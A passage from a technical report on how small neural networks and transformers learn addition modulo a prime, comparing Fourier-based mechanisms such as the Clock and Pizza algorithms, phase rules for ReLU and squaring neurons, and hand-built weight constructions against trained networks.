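| 288° | −0.844 | 0 | 0.753 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.510. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives a logit of 0.64, compared with 0.60 from the exact integral. The two neighbouring candidates have logits of 0.39 and 0.41, so the network correctly outputs 2.

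These five neurons get all 49 sums modulo 7 right. Eleven evenly spaced phases at one frequency are enough for all 12,769 sums modulo 113, although the margins are tiny. Perfect accuracy therefore requires very few ReLU neurons, so the trained network's 512 neurons must serve some other purpose, such as lowering the loss.

### How closely the trained networks follow the integral

Yip and colleagues studied one network in detail, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Its sums differed from the integral by at most 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The average gap between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. By a new calculation, that many independent random phases with equal widths would typically give a much larger error, about 30%.

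The gaps are nearly as uneven as random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the network's accuracy must come from how its widths and phases fit together. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand this arrangement.

They also calculated an upper limit on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on all pairs of inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at any point under a neuron's rectangle, the error is at most twice the distance to that neuron's phase. Adding these errors and a term for output phases that are not exactly doubled gave limits of 48% to 70%. Because these limits are below 100%, the formula puts a real constraint on the layer.

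A wrong rule for the phases would have failed this test. If the output phases had been unrelated to the input phases, the phase term alone would have exceeded 1,000%. The average discrepancy was about 0.5 to 1.3 degrees. The limits are still far above the true error and too loose to guarantee correct answers. They also leave out some smaller contributions, including the neurons' constants and the path that bypasses them.

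Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random starting points and training pairs. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. The doubled-phase rule held closely at every key frequency in 78 of the 100.

They calculated errors only for these 100 networks, which gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. The sums were close to the integral in 295 (82%) of them. This is good evidence that the mechanism is common, but the 51 networks left out are the ones most likely to be exceptions.

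The test for evenly spread phases is weaker. It requires the average gap between phases to be larger than the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of the 100 networks passed. Independent random phases have an average gap about equal to the standard deviation, so this result doesn't show that training spread the phases more evenly than chance.

### The second wave

The integral predicts logits of the Pizza form, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). But in the network Yip and colleagues studied in detail, this form explained only 86% of the variance, while plain cosines in a+b−c explained 98%.

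They traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker wave in the input weights. It usually has twice the neuron's main frequency and a phase of 2φ + π. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The |x|/2 part produces the Pizza logits, and the x/2 part passes the second wave on unchanged. After multiplication by the output weights and summing over the phases, the second wave contributes a positive multiple of

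−cos(w(2a−c)) − cos(w(2b−c)) = −2cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

The left side lowers the logits of the remainders of 2a and 2b, where a network with one phase for both numbers tends to have false peaks. The right side shows that the second wave raises the correct answer's logit when |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is close to zero, where Pizza is weakest.

In a new calculation, making the second wave 18% as strong as the main one narrows the range of the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) from 0–1 to 0.42–0.72. This raises the share of variance that plain cosines explain from 81% to 98.9%, close to the 98% that Yip and colleagues measured.

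The five cosines explained 95% of the original transformer's logits, but they fit the logits of a network that cannot multiply in attention even better. This weakens the evidence from replacing the original transformer's logits.

In the original transformer, at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention forms almost no products, averaging and ReLU alone would produce waves in a+b that explain about 81% of what W_L reads, but the measured figures are 93% to 97%. Something must be reducing the dependence on a−b, perhaps a second wave as in Yip's networks, but the replacements don't identify it.

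### From the integral to a set of weights

Later studies support the main parts of this account. In their network for p = 23, He and colleagues found the doubled phase. They also found phases spread evenly enough that the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ each averaged close to zero. Swaroop extended the integral to neurons with separate phases for a and b by integrating over both. The resulting average contribution, which Wang and colleagues also derived, has no factor that depends on a−b.

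There are other ways to multiply with ReLU. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) starts from the identity

cos(α+β) = ½[(cos α + cos β)² − (sin α + sin β)² − (cos 2α + cos 2β)].

It approximates each square with eight ReLU neurons, whose outputs add up to a piecewise linear function. The last bracket subtracts waves of double frequency, much as the second wave does in the trained networks. Each frequency uses 36 neurons. A network built this way would also have logits close to a sum of cosines, but its neurons would not have phases spread around a circle.

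For someone rebuilding the layer, the work of Yip and colleagues replaces fitted polynomials with a rule for the weights. To build a neuron with frequency k and phase φ:

1. Set the input weight for each number x to cos(wx + φ), using the same weights for a and b.
2. Add a weaker wave, −0.18 cos(2wx + 2φ), to reduce the dependence on a−b.
3. Set the output weight to each candidate c to cos(wc + 2φ).
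4. Choose the phases and amplitudes of all neurons with that frequency so that the rectangles cover the circle evenly.

The strength of 0.18 in step 2 comes from the calculation above, not from Yip and colleagues.

This rule describes each neuron with a frequency, a phase and an amplitude, so 512 neurons need 1,536 numbers, compared with 131,072 weights in the transformer's corresponding matrices. Yip and colleagues list nearly the same ingredients, along with the planes in which the embedding and output weights place each circle, but they leave building such a network to future work.

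Swaroop's hand-built networks show roughly how wide a network must be when the phases are random. They used cosine weights, separate phases for a and b, and all frequencies modulo 97. The ReLU networks averaged 75% accuracy with 128 neurons, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512.

The rule covers a transformer with fixed attention. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the neurons at frequencies 35 and 52 also receive products that attention has already formed. Someone building the network by hand would have to work out how ReLU combines these with the products that ReLU itself forms.

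## Comparing hand-written and trained weights neuron by neuron

Gromov's formula gives every weight of a neuron, so we can compare it with a trained network weight by weight. For p = 97, a neuron in his two-layer network has 291 weights, 97 each for a, b and c. The formula produces all of them from a frequency, two phases and a scale. This comparison is a much stricter test than accuracy, because we would not expect the weights of a network that added in some other way to fit the formula.

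### Differences that do not count

Two networks can carry out the same computation with different numbers in their weight matrices. A fair comparison has to ignore the following differences.

- The order of the neurons. The logits are a sum over neurons, so neuron 70 in one network may correspond to neuron 3 in another.
- The scale of each layer. If a ReLU neuron's input weights double and its output weights halve, its contribution to the logits stays the same. For a squaring neuron, the output weights have to shrink to a quarter.
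- A common shift of phases. Adding s to every a and t to every b adds s + t to every answer, so the addition table keeps its form. In Gromov's formula, this shifts φ1 by ws, φ2 by wt and the output phase by w(s + t) in every neuron of that frequency.
- The labels of the frequencies. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero d modulo p also preserves the table, since da + db = d(a + b), but it turns each frequency into another one.

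Because of the phase shifts, comparing φ1 between networks is meaningless. The shifts cancel in φ1 + φ2 minus the output phase, so that quantity can be compared.

McCracken and colleagues relabel frequencies to compare neurons that look very different at first. With p = 113 and k = 14, the weights jump up and down from one number to the next. They trace a single slow wave when read in steps of 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of a full cycle of 113. After this relabelling, the inputs to a neuron from a network without attention had the same shape as those to neurons from two kinds of transformer.

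McCracken and colleagues relabel each neuron separately, which is fair for comparing shapes but discards the combination of frequencies. A network with one frequency would look the same as a network with five. Comparing whole networks requires multiplying all of a network's frequencies by the same number. For example, multiplying by 8 turns the transformer's key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. The 3,819,816 possible sets of five fall into 68,211 families whose members can be turned into one another this way, so most pairs of sets can't be matched by relabeling.

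### Phases and frequencies of single neurons

Gromov trained networks of squaring neurons on about half of all input pairs, using plain gradient descent or AdamW. His formula predicts that the sum of the input phases, φ1 + φ2, minus the output phase is zero in every neuron. In the trained networks, the values clustered strongly around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

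The network could have been accurate even if its neurons had not followed the rule closely. By a new calculation, if they missed it by random amounts of up to 90 degrees in either direction, the useful wave would still have 64% of its full strength, and a wide enough network would add perfectly. The cluster at zero is good evidence for the formula, because the values would have spread evenly around the circle if training had left the phases unrelated.

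Gromov's trained networks also differ from his formula in two ways. First, their phases are not independent random numbers, and cancel the unwanted terms better than the formula's phases do. When he took the Fourier transform of the trained network's logit for the answer 6, he saw peaks only for a + b = 6, while the hand-written network also had faint peaks for 2a = 6, 2b = 6 and a − b = 6. Second, the trained weights are less pure waves than the formula's. Gromov measured purity with the inverse participation ratio, which adds up the fourth powers of a neuron's Fourier coefficients and is high when a few of them dominate. The trained networks never quite reached the formula's value, although more training and more data narrowed the gap.

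He and colleagues made a similar comparison for their 512-neuron network with p = 23, where each neuron has a single input phase φ and the output phase should be 2φ. When they plotted the two phases against each other, the points lay on the predicted line. Each neuron also had one dominant frequency, whereas with random weights the strongest of the 11 frequencies would carry only about 27% of a neuron's power on average (a new calculation). The waves were also nearly the same size across neurons.

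He and colleagues chose conditions that favour a clean result. They trained on all 529 pairs, which they say makes training more stable and the network easier to interpret. They add that the network can learn the task with fewer neurons, but its mechanism is much easier to see with many. Their findings are about wide, well-trained networks, and narrower ones may be messier.

He and colleagues also explain why the phases line up. At the start of training, every neuron contains a small wave of every frequency, each with a random size and phase. Let D be the difference between 2φ and the output phase for one of these waves. For squaring neurons with small initial weights, they show that the wave grows at a rate governed by cos D, while D moves towards zero at a rate governed by sin D. A wave that starts out large and nearly aligned therefore grows fastest and soon dominates the neuron.

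This is a reason to expect aligned neurons even if the network could be accurate without them. It also implies that each neuron's final frequency depends largely on its random starting weights, which would explain why runs that differ only in those weights end up with different key frequencies.

### Groups of neurons that match a construction

A neuron can have the right frequency and phases even if the network fails, because the unwanted terms cancel only across neurons. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) therefore compares whole groups of neurons with constructions that Tian derived algebraically. The networks have one-hot inputs, quadratic activations and a squared-error loss.

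Tian writes each wave in a neuron's weights as a complex number whose size is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase. The loss then depends on the weights only through certain sums, taken over neurons, of products of three such numbers. For every frequency, one of these sums represents the useful wave. The network reaches the lowest possible loss if these useful sums equal 1 and all the others are zero.

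The sums make it possible to assemble solutions from parts. Suppose one small group of neurons makes some of the unwanted sums zero and another group makes the rest zero. Multiplying every neuron in the first group by every neuron in the second, number by number, produces a combined group whose sums are the products of the corresponding sums in the two groups. Every unwanted sum is therefore zero in the combined group.

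Three neurons with φ1 = φ2 = 0°, 120° and 240° cancel every unwanted term except the false peaks at 2a and 2b. Adding three neurons with the same φ1 values but φ2 shifted by 180° removes the false peaks, because the new neurons produce them with the opposite sign. Six neurons per frequency are therefore enough for an exact solution.

Even four neurons are almost enough. One of Tian's four-neuron groups has these phases:

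| Phase for a | Phase for b | Output phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 90° | 270° | 0° |
| 0° | 270° | 270° |
| 90° | 180° | 270° |

Seven of the eight unwanted terms cancel. The remaining one depends only on c, so it favours the same candidates for every input. It is also larger than the useful wave (2.83 compared with 2). A network can correct it with one six-neuron group at another frequency. The squared inputs of those six neurons have a constant sum, so adding the same list of numbers to each neuron's output weights adds the same amounts to the logits for every input. With one such group and four neurons for every other frequency, the network needs 2p neurons.

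Tian trained networks with 512 neurons on 90% of the pairs for p = 23, 71 and 127, with five random starting points each. He grouped the neurons by frequency and used an exhaustive search to split each group into factors. About 95% of the groups split into factors with an error of around 0.04, for weights whose overall size is about 1. About 98% of these had one of the structures he predicted.

This match is hard to get by chance, because four neurons at one frequency have 24 amplitudes and phases, and by a new count the construction leaves only about five of them free. The theory also predicts that one six-neuron group of the correcting kind is enough for a network, whatever the value of p. The share of such groups fell from 11% at p = 23 to 2% at p = 127, but the average number per network was between 1.2 and 1.4 for all three values of p.

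The match also depends on the type of network. At p = 23, Tian's networks, which use squaring neurons, end up using fewer than 60 of their 512 neurons, while the ReLU network of He and colleagues keeps all 512 active. Weight decay probably explains the difference. Replacing one squaring neuron with two identical ones that each contribute half as much raises the sum of squared weights by 26%, because a neuron's contribution scales with the cube of its weights. The same split leaves the sum unchanged for ReLU neurons, so weight decay does not favor using fewer of them.

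Tian's results also show that a hand-built network can give correct answers using a construction that training doesn't produce. In his experiments, gradient descent never produced some of his valid constructions, including the nine-neuron group from the hand-written examples for p = 7 and p = 113. The 45-neuron network made of five such groups still matches the trained transformer in accuracy, key frequencies and loss.

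Conversely, training could find solutions outside Tian's list, because his conditions are sufficient for the lowest loss but not necessary. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), a follow-up, also acknowledges that other optimal solutions may exist. The 95% therefore measures what training did in these networks, and the figure could be lower in others.

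### Why some networks use every frequency

Trained networks differ most clearly in how many frequencies they use. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer used every frequency, but those with a trained embedding or a second hidden layer used only a handful. A hand-built network with the wrong number of frequencies for its architecture would not match a trained one, even if every neuron had the right form.

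With a squared-error loss, as in Gromov's and Tian's networks, a network needs every frequency to reproduce the target. This is because the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and such a function contains every frequency in equal amounts.

Cross-entropy has no such fixed target, but larger margins lower the loss. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked which weights of a given size maximize the smallest margin over all input pairs. They proved that in a network with one layer of at least 4(p−1) squaring neurons, every neuron in the best solution has a single frequency, and every frequency appears.

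The proof starts by giving all input pairs equal weight. It also replaces the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, so that the total margin splits into contributions from each neuron. This makes it possible to find the best single neurons, which have one frequency each. The last step combines these neurons so that every pair has the same margin, which proves that the solution is the best possible.

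A short calculation, new to this report, shows why it helps to use every frequency. For p = 113, each cosine sums to −1 over the 112 wrong candidates. If the cosines' strengths total 1, the right answer therefore leads the wrong ones by 1.009 on average, whichever frequencies the network uses. The smallest lead can equal this average only if all the leads are equal, which requires all 56 frequencies at equal strength. With the transformer's five frequencies, the smallest lead is 0.48, and with one frequency it is 0.0015.

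The theorem depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues add up the cubes of the neurons' lengths, where a neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Replacing one squaring neuron with several smaller ones that together compute the same function leaves this total unchanged. Ordinary weight decay adds up the squares of the lengths instead, and the same replacement increases that total. For the same sum of squares and the same number of squaring neurons per frequency, the five frequencies would give a margin about 1.6 times as large as all 56.

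The same reasoning suggests why trained embeddings reduce the number of frequencies. In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs, the strength of a frequency is the product of the weights into the neurons and the weights out of them. Ordinary weight decay then penalizes using many frequencies no more than using a few, so the network can use all of them to increase its margin. A trained embedding or a second hidden layer adds a third factor to the product. The penalty for spreading the signal across frequencies then becomes the same as for squaring neurons, and five frequencies again do better than 56.

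This explanation is a conjecture. It assumes that training finds the smallest-norm weights for a given margin, and it does not account for how training reaches them.

Morwani and colleagues' theorem is also about the best possible weights and doesn't guarantee that training will find them, so they trained networks on addition modulo 71. When they used squaring neurons and penalized weight size by their own measure, the margin approached the predicted maximum. ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty also developed single-frequency neurons. The researchers point out that squaring neurons can fit every pair without sparse frequencies, though with a smaller margin, so even this simple architecture can answer correctly without the Fourier structure.

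### Features that change while the loss stays flat

A comparison of weights also depends on how long the network has trained, and the training loss can be a poor guide to how far training has progressed. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they chose before drawing the runs, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Over the same updates, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%.

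Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also found that the share of variance in the neurons' outputs that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. The final figure is close to the 11% that the Fourier explanation predicts for ReLU neurons with a single frequency. For squaring neurons, the share would be 40%.

The neurons' outputs became useful before the network used them well. At various points in training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted new output weights to the training pairs, without putting them into the network. Accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90% with these weights more than 3,000 updates earlier than with the network's own. A comparison limited to the neurons' inputs could therefore find a good match in a network that still gave many wrong answers.

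The training method makes such changes more likely. It moves the weights by a fixed distance at each update, regardless of the gradient's size, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained a one-block transformer with these updates for p = 89 and 113. The transformer's training loss rose while its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100%.

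Two networks, or one network at two different times, can therefore have the same training loss but very different features. The loss on unseen pairs would almost certainly have fallen as the features improved. But accuracy on those pairs can stop changing before the features do. In Gromov's networks, the weights continued to become purer waves after accuracy on unseen pairs had reached 100%, and only later levelled off. Comparing the weights with his formula as soon as accuracy was perfect would have shown a worse match than comparing them later.

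### Neurons inside transformers

Most of these comparisons use two-layer networks with one-hot inputs, where a neuron's weight for each number is directly visible. In a transformer, finding these weights requires multiplying the embedding by the attention matrices and the neurons' input weights. This gives a fixed weight for each number only if the attention weights do not change with the input.

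*Assign and Add* examines a transformer in which this is nearly true. The network adds numbers modulo 59 that appear either directly or as the values of variables. Its second attention layer finds the two numbers and passes on approximately the sum of two vectors, one for each number. When such sums were fed directly to the neurons, the rest of the network added all but two of the 3,481 pairs correctly. The neurons must therefore do the multiplying, as in Gromov's network.

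The study compared the input to one neuron, from one training run, with Gromov's formula. Attention applies the same matrix to both numbers, so the two waves in that input should have the same phase. The neuron therefore probably matches the network of He and colleagues more closely. The comparison also leaves out the neuron's output weights, so it doesn't test the rule that connects the phases.

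McCracken and colleagues tested many more neurons, in networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced every neuron's input, in every layer, with the sum of a sine in a and a sine in b. In transformers, the same replacement worked well only for the first layer. Later layers also needed waves in a+b, so some neurons received products already formed earlier in the network. Narrower networks had neurons with a second frequency, and a few neurons in very wide networks had half-integer frequencies, which Gromov's formula does not include.

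These fits show that waves of the expected form are common across architectures, but unchanged accuracy is a weak test of a replacement. The fits also describe only the neurons' inputs, which look alike in transformers that combine a and b in different ways. The phase rule is a stricter test because it relates a neuron's inputs to its outputs, but the best evidence for it in transformers comes from the networks of Yip and colleagues, in which attention could not multiply.

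## Clock and Pizza, two mechanisms with the same accuracy and frequencies

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs. Both add perfectly and place the numbers on circles, as the Fourier algorithm requires, but they seem to combine them in different ways. Model B has ordinary attention, which can multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Model A has constant attention weights, so its attention can only add. Zhong and colleagues use the name Clock for the Fourier algorithm with multiplication, which they attribute to Model B, and Pizza for the mechanism they found in Model A. Either mechanism works with any set of frequencies, so accuracy and key frequencies can't show which of the two a network uses.

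### How Pizza adds on a 12-hour dial

Both mechanisms start by placing a and b on a circle. Clock adds the two angles, whereas Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. With w short for w_k, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, at 87% of the radius. Doubling the angle of 2 gives 4, the sum. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, at half the radius. Doubling the angle of 8 also gives 4, which is correct because 10 + 6 = 16, or 4 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. The points closer to this line than to the line for any other sum form two opposite slices, hence the name Pizza.

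The network has to double the angle, and it can do so with absolute values. If t is the angle of the midpoint, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to a multiple of cos 2t, which explains 99.1% of its variance (a new calculation). The same difference with the axes turned by 45 degrees approximates sin 2t. Taking absolute values also removes the sign of cos(w(a−b)/2), so that opposite slices give the same answer. After comparison with each candidate c, the logit at one frequency is

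|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

Trained networks use many ReLU neurons with different phases instead of four absolute values, and Yip and colleagues explained their sum as numerical integration.

Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When the midpoint is the centre, every candidate has a logit of zero.

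Adding a second frequency helps, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency need not be opposite at another. At frequency 2, every angle doubles, so 1 and 7 both land at 2 o'clock and their midpoint is on the rim. However, this frequency gives the same score to answers that are six hours apart, so 8 and 2 are still tied. No set of frequencies breaks this tie on a 12-hour dial, because odd frequencies keep 1 and 7 opposite and even ones always give 8 and 2 the same score.

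With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on the circle. Model A's main frequencies are 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is smallest, at 0.027, when the numbers differ by 26. For those pairs, the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the right answer still gets a clear score.

Model A also has three weaker circles with twice the frequency of the main ones. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. The midpoint on such a circle enters the logits with a negative sign and contributes

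−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 1 and 7 on the dial, this lowers the logit of 2 and raises that of 8, breaking the tie that ordinary frequencies leave. Yip and colleagues later traced the same expression to a second wave in the neurons' input weights. These circles have little effect in the finished Model A, where removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. They seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network after 600 epochs, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

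### What distinguishes Model A from Model B

Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of Model A's embedding at a time and compared all 205,379 logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each of the three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%.

The Clock and Pizza formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)). By a new calculation using the same measure, each formula would therefore explain 80% of the variance in the logits of a perfect network of the other kind. Pizza's 99% is well above that level and is good evidence for Pizza, but 75% is no evidence for Clock.

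They also tested accuracy with only some of the circles and defined two metrics for sorting networks automatically:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With a single circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for particular values of a−b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a−b. The two formulas predict this if the logits contain some error, because a Pizza network has almost no signal at some differences. The exact Pizza formula would get every sum modulo 59 right with one frequency, since its factor never reaches zero.

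Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. For each triple (a, b, c), one computes the gradients of the logit of c with respect to the two embeddings and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The metric is the average of this cosine over many triples, and Zhong and colleagues used 100 random ones. A network that depends only on the sum of the two embeddings scores 100%.

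Model A would therefore score close to 100% whatever its neurons computed, because its attention adds the two embeddings before they reach the neurons. The score rules out multiplication of the separate inputs, but it isn't evidence that the neurons compute the absolute value. In a new calculation for an ideal Clock network, the angle between the two gradients is w(a−b) at each frequency, so their average similarity is zero. Model B's 33% is too high to be sampling error, so Model B is not a perfect Clock either.

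Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is

(average standard deviation among pairs with the same a−b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

The score is 0 if the correct logit depends only on a−b and close to 1 if a−b makes no difference. The two scores mean that a−b can account for up to 97% of the variance of the correct logits in Model A, but at most 28% in Model B.

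This metric does not measure how large the variation is. An ideal Clock network gives every correct answer the same logit, so its score would be zero divided by zero. In a network close to Clock, the score depends entirely on small deviations from that ideal. For example, Model B's correct logits varied with a+b after Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles. They conjecture that the last step, which turns the angle into logits, is imperfect.

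The metrics also can't show whether a network uses an absolute value. The hand-built network that adds its two inputs and squares the result has the factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) in its logits, so it scores 0 on distance irrelevance and 100% on gradient symmetricity, the same scores as an ideal Pizza network. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output pattern for a similar reason. They prove that any combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that is symmetric in a and b has the form cos(w(a−b)/2) times a function of a+b. The factor therefore comes from adding the inputs, whatever nonlinear step follows.

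### The effect of attention and width

To find out when each mechanism appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and constant attention in the same network. Their attention rate α gives each head the weights

α × (learned weights) + (1 − α) × (constant weights).

An attention rate of 1 is ordinary attention, as in Model B, and a rate of 0 is the constant attention of Model A.

At a width of 128, networks changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increased. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher rate before Clock took over, and the boundary was almost a straight line. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this to linear layers becoming more capable with width while each attention weight remains a single number, so extra width benefits Pizza more than Clock.

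Ordinary attention does not guarantee that a network learns Clock. At a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1, training produced a Pizza network after several tries, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Another network with ordinary attention went through a Pizza-like stage early in training, and the pattern gradually disappeared. We therefore can't infer the mechanism from the architecture, and the mechanism may change during training.

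The same change of mechanism appeared when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave a and b separate embeddings, or added an "=" symbol to the input. The last variant brings the set-up closer to that of Nanda and colleagues.

These comparisons leave out most of the accurate networks. Zhong and colleagues included only those whose first four principal components, the main directions of variation in the embedding, were almost pure waves. This condition held for 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or looping, Lissajous-like curves. Plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other produces a Lissajous curve, so some of these networks may have used the same waves in a different arrangement, though this is a guess. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

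### Why restricted loss can't tell them apart

Restricted loss is the loss recomputed with only the products in which a and b have the same key frequency. A Pizza network passes this test as easily as a Clock network. The following proof is new to this report.

Write x for w(a−b). The Pizza factor has the Fourier series

|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/(3π)) cos x − (4/(15π)) cos 2x + (4/(35π)) cos 3x − …

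To get the logit, multiply each term by cos(w(a+b−c)):

1. The constant 2/π gives (2/π) cos(w(a+b−c)), the Clock logit times 0.64.
2. The term in cos x gives (2/(3π)) [cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c))]. These waves have frequency 2k in one number and do not depend on the other.
3. The term in cos 2x gives waves with frequency 3k in one number and k in the other. In general, the term in cos nx gives frequencies (n+1)k and (n−1)k.

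Computing restricted loss deletes everything from step 2 onwards, because the two frequencies in those waves differ. The remainder is about 0.64 times the Clock logits at the same frequencies, so every answer is correct. (On whole numbers, a few distant terms of the series coincide with the first and must be kept, but for p = 59 they change the factor only in the fourth decimal place.) The 40-term version that Nanda and colleagues used also keeps waves at the key frequencies that depend only on a or only on b. Keeping them makes no difference for their main network, because none of its key frequencies is equivalent to twice another.

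For a small example, take p = 7 and one frequency, and multiply all logits by 10. The pairs 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all have the answer 2. In a Pizza network, its logit is 10, 9.0, 6.2 and 2.2 respectively. After restriction it is 6.4 in every case. The mean losses over all 49 pairs are:

| Network | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.95 |
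| Pizza | 0.277 | 0.165 | 3.34 |

Restriction leaves the Clock network's loss unchanged and lowers the Pizza network's loss by 40%. The convexity argument shows that it can never raise the Pizza network's mean loss over the full grid. Removing the key frequencies leaves the Clock network with chance-level loss (ln 7 = 1.95) and makes the Pizza network worse than chance, because the remaining factor is negative for pairs that are nearly opposite.

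In the trained transformers of Nanda and colleagues, restriction lowered the loss and removing the key frequencies left the models worse than chance, so they resemble the second row more than the first. This doesn't show that they use Pizza, because random leftovers in the logits would have the same effects. But if they did use it, restricted and excluded loss would not have revealed that Pizza had been mistaken for Clock.

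The deleted terms contain the information that could distinguish the two mechanisms. The waves cos(w(2a−c)) and cos(w(2b−c)) are each one third as strong as cos(w(a+b−c)) in a Pizza network and absent in a Clock network.

### What the original transformer may be doing

In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, attention forms products at only two of the five key frequencies, so at the other three the network starts as Pizza does, by adding the embeddings. With plain Pizza, a wave in a+b would explain about 81% of what the map from neurons to logits reads. Nanda and colleagues measured the following values:

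| Key frequency | Products formed in attention | Variance explained by a wave in a+b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Almost none | 93.2% and 93.5% |
| 41 | Almost none | 97.0% and 97.0% |
| 42 | Almost none | 96.4% and 96.4% |
| 35 | Yes | 96.8% and 96.5% |
| 52 | Yes | 97.4% and 98.2% |

The two values are for the cosine and the sine. None of the five frequencies follows the plain Pizza formula. Based on the unexplained variance, Pizza's dependence on a−b could remain at up to about 56% of the strength of the wave in a+b at frequency 14, and up to about 36% at frequency 41.

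The frequencies also don't fall into two clear groups. Frequency 52 has the best fit and 14 the worst, as we would expect if attention helped at 52, but 41 fits slightly better than 35. The output is therefore close to Clock at every frequency, even where attention doesn't multiply.

A mixed mechanism would account for this: attention would supply some of the products at frequencies 35 and 52, while at the other three frequencies the network would average the inputs, as in Pizza, and correct for most of the dependence on a−b. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that some networks use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. For this transformer, however, the mixed mechanism is only an inference from measurements that Nanda and colleagues made for other purposes.

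One could test this inference by fixing every attention weight at ½ in the trained network and measuring the wave in a+b again at each key frequency. If the inference is right, the wave should become weaker or more dependent on a−b at 35 and 52, and change very little at 14, 41 and 42. If the neurons do nearly all the multiplying at every frequency, the wave should hardly change at 35 and 52 either.

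### Approximate cosets and one abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same abstract algorithm. Their idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share only one number below 91.

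A neuron can pick out a coset if its frequency divides the modulus. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so the neuron treats all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 alike. A prime modulus has no such divisors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset around c as the set

c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d,

taken modulo p, where d is the step that moves a number to the next position on the circle for that frequency. Its members are not equivalent, but their scores are similar if they are close together on the circle.

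For p = 113 and frequency 14, neighbours on the circle are 8 apart. If the right answer is 37, the candidates 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53 all score at least 0.99 out of 1. At frequency 35, neighbours are 42 apart and the five closest candidates are 66, 108, 37, 79 and 8, so only 37 is in both sets.

In the abstract algorithm, a network uses a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and gives its neurons phases that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. The algorithm doesn't specify how the neurons find these cosets. McCracken and colleagues compare this with breadth-first search, a way to explore a graph that is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or a queue. In their account, Clock and Pizza can still compute the features with very different circuits.

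There is some evidence that networks favour this kind of structure. For addition modulo 66, all the tested architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. There would be no obvious reason for this preference if networks used sines and cosines merely for convenience.

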